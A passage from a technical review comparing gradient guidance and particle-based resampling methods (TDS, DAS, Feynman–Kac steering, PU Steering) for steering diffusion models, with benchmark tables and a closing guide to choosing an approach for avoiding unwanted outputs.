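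- If it lands at 2, the factors are 0.83 and 1.19, and the weight is about 0.99.

Without guidance, the two weights would be 1.17 and 0.83. Good gradients therefore keep the weights nearly even, so resampling discards fewer particles. TDS improved on unweighted guidance in simulations and image tests, even with as few as two particles.

TDS relies on predicted endings for both the gradient and the intermediate weights, and those predictions are least reliable early on. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) addresses this with DAS, which adds tempering. According to *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, DAS multiplies the reward by a factor that rises from 0 in pure noise to 1 at the end. With a penalty of 5 and a factor of 0.2, a particle predicted to crash keeps 37% of its weight rather than the 0.7% it would keep without tempering, so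 a wrong prediction has less effect.

On two mixtures of normal distributions, DAS found all of the target's clusters. Fine-tuned models missed some, and guidance without weights achieved low rewards. On Stable Diffusion, DAS matched or exceeded the rewards of fine-tuned models without losing diversity. Those rewards measured aesthetics and human preference, so the tests don't show how DAS affects harmful content.

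### Comparisons using the same score

Singhal and colleagues compared their particle method, Feynman–Kac steering, with gradient guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ImageReward as the score for both.

| Method | ImageReward | GenEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, one sample | 0.187 | 0.44 | 2.4 s |
| Gradient guidance, one sample | 0.668 | 0.45 | 20 s |
| Four particles | 0.898 | 0.54 | 8.1 s |
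| Four particles with gradients | 1.290 | 0.56 | 55 s |

Four particles did better than the single gradient-guided sample in less than half the time. Much of that advantage comes from choosing the best of four finished images, whereas gradient guidance produced only one. Ordinary best-of-four sampling already scored 0.737 on ImageReward and 0.52 on GenEval. Adding gradients to the particles raised the preference score considerably but hardly improved the match with the prompt.

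The toxicity test on SSD-LM comes closer to comparing the two methods with the same trained critic. According to the separate classifier, eight particles with the trained critic made 38.0% of texts toxic, compared with 29.7% using predicted endings and 22.6% for gradient guidance. Perplexity was 23.2 for the unguided model, 26.9 with the trained critic and 40.3 with gradients, so gradients damaged fluency more. Between 91% and 94% of three-word sequences were distinct in every case.

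Although the test steers towards toxicity and compares eight particles with one guided sample, it suggests that a critic can be more useful for ranking texts than for guiding their generation with gradients.

A better critic helps both parts of the combined method. Singhal and colleagues ran four guided particles on ImageNet and measured the probability that a classifier gave to the requested class. This probability averaged 0.59 when the score was computed from predicted endings, as in TDS, and 0.88 when the score was trained on noisy images. The same score supplied both the gradients and the weights, so the test doesn't show which benefited more.

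Liang and colleagues found the opposite ranking of selection and guidance. They compared best-of-N, sequential Monte Carlo and guidance from their critic's gradient on two image models they had already trained with reinforcement learning. On the human-preference score HPSv2.1, a single guided sample scored higher than best-of-N on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it scored lower than best-of-N but higher than sequential Monte Carlo. Guidance followed by best-of-N scored highest on both models.

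It is unclear whether the methods shared one critic. The main text describes a particle sampler that scores predicted images with the reward model, while the appendix mentions "the same reward model or critic". The particle sampler's published weight formula also has the missing-denominator error described earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence against correctly weighted selection. The study reports neither unsafe rates nor diversity for this comparison.

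### Better weights and matched running time

Gleich and Schmidler compute the weights from actual continuations instead of the predicted ending. They run the generator to the end several times from each noisy sample and average the classifier's probabilities. To save computation, they use mostly coarse runs with few steps and add a correction from a smaller number of finer runs, a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo.

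The task was to generate faces with specified combinations of age and gender. TFG and DPS are gradient methods. The time is how long each method would need for a 95% chance of producing at least one valid image.

| Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TFG alone | 79% | 6.5 s |
| TDS, 16 particles | 56% | 376 s |
| New weights with DPS steps, 16 particles | 86% | 115 s |
| New weights with TFG steps, 16 particles | 93% | 88 s |

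TDS and the version with DPS steps move particles in the same way, so most of the improvement from 56% to 86% probably comes from the weights. In this test, selecting with poor predictions was worse than not selecting. The new weights also preserved more variety. On CIFAR-10, the final particles came from an average of 6.1 starting particles, compared with 2.3 for TDS at its standard strength. When Gleich and Schmidler doubled the strength of TDS, the average fell to 1.2.

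Gleich and Schmidler matched computation most fairly in a test on six ImageNet classes. They compared one run of four guided particles with the four to eight separate TFG samples that could be generated in the same time. A run succeeded if at least one of its images showed the requested class. The separate samples succeeded in 68% of runs and the particles in 61%.

Particle selection did better than separate samples for tandem bicycles (48% compared with 35%), where a single TFG sample succeeded only 10% of the time. The difference was too small to matter for hamsters, the other very difficult class, and separate samples did better on the four easier classes. Selection seems worthwhile only when retrying rarely works, which matches the driving results.

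The number of samples also matters. Kim, Shin and colleagues compared best-of-N with a particle sampler that returned its highest-scoring image. With four samples, best-of-N averaged 0.74 on ImageReward and the particle sampler averaged 0.69. With 64, best-of-N averaged 1.35 and the particle sampler 1.44. Adding LiDAR's gradients raised the particle sampler's scores to 1.07 with four samples and 1.51 with 64, so guidance helped more when there were fewer particles to choose from.

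### Avoiding unwanted images

The comparison closest to a safety application comes from Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. Their method, PU Steering, pushes samples away from an unwanted class with an existing guidance method and corrects the result with particle weights. Its target is

$$\sigma(x)\propto p_0(x)\,\big(1-p(c\mid x)\big)^{\lambda}$$

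where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that sample $x$ belongs to the unwanted class $c$. With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary conditioning on avoiding the class, and a larger $\lambda$ is stricter.

The method trains its critic during generation, using examples of the unwanted class as positives and the current particles as unlabelled data. Guidance and resampling change which particles are present, so the training loss reweights them to match the unguided generator.

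The first test used a mixture of twelve clusters, three of them unwanted, with 1,024 samples per method. The distance in the table measures how far the samples are from the true target distribution, so it rises if a method distorts or drops the wanted clusters.

| Method | Unwanted share | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 25.3% | 3.6 |
| Simple negative guidance, strong | 1.8% | 20.5 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance, moderate | 5.2% | 1.6 |
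| Dynamic Negative Guidance, strong | 1.5% | 3.5 |
| PU Steering | 1.2% | 1.8 |
| Exact gradient | 1.2% | 1.5 |

Simple negative guidance reverses the direction that normally produces the unwanted class. It collapsed onto a few of the wanted clusters, so gradients can reduce variety too. Dynamic Negative Guidance, which adjusts the strength of the guidance to the estimated risk, did much better. The exact gradient gave the best result without any selection, as the theory predicts, but is available only in artificial problems like this one.

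On CIFAR-10, Takagi and Sugiyama used an existing method, the Safe Denoiser, to avoid generating images of planes or of all vehicles. At the same guidance strength, adding weights and resampling gave better combinations of avoidance and image quality across the whole range tested. Variety was no worse over most of that range, but it was measured by comparing 256 randomly chosen images, and each setting had 80 separate runs of 128 particles. If the images came from all the runs, only about one pair in 80 came from the same run, so the measure would mostly miss a loss of variety within a run.

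Another test used Stable Diffusion to paint a café at night while suppressing Van Gogh's style. A style detector gave an average probability of Van Gogh's style of 23.5% with 128 particles and 27.6% with 64. The reference figure was 23.8%, from the quarter of unguided images least like Van Gogh's. PU Steering avoided the style better than the guidance methods and produced higher-quality images. Whether it would do as well on violent or sexual images depends on how accurately its critic could recognise them.

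### When to use each approach

None of these studies compares gradient guidance with particle selection on both unsafe rate and diversity at equal computation. Takagi and Sugiyama measure similar outcomes, but they compare guidance alone with guidance plus selection and don't match running times in their main comparison. Gleich and Schmidler match running times, but they test whether the generator produces a requested class and don't report diversity for that test. The table is therefore based partly on theory and on tests of other goals.

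| Condition | Approach to try first |
|---|---|
| The generator is usually safe and there is time to check finished outputs | redraw unsafe outputs, without either approach |
| The output is text or another sequence of tokens | particle selection |
| The safety check gives only a yes-or-no answer and there is no trained critic | particle selection, or lookahead guidance if unsafe samples are common enough |
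| A critic trained on noisy samples has reliable gradients | gradient guidance |
| The generator almost never proposes a safe output | gradients to propose steps, with particle weights to correct them |
| The critic ranks samples well but its gradients produce unrealistic outputs | particle selection |
| Safe routes lie on both sides of an obstacle | particle selection, with gradients if safe routes are rare |
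| Memory allows only one sample at a time | gradient guidance if its derivatives fit, otherwise redrawing |
| The user needs several different outputs at once | gradient guidance, or a separate particle run for each output |
| The outputs must keep the generator's proportions of safe behaviour | particle weights, with or without gradients, and enough particles to pass the convergence checks |
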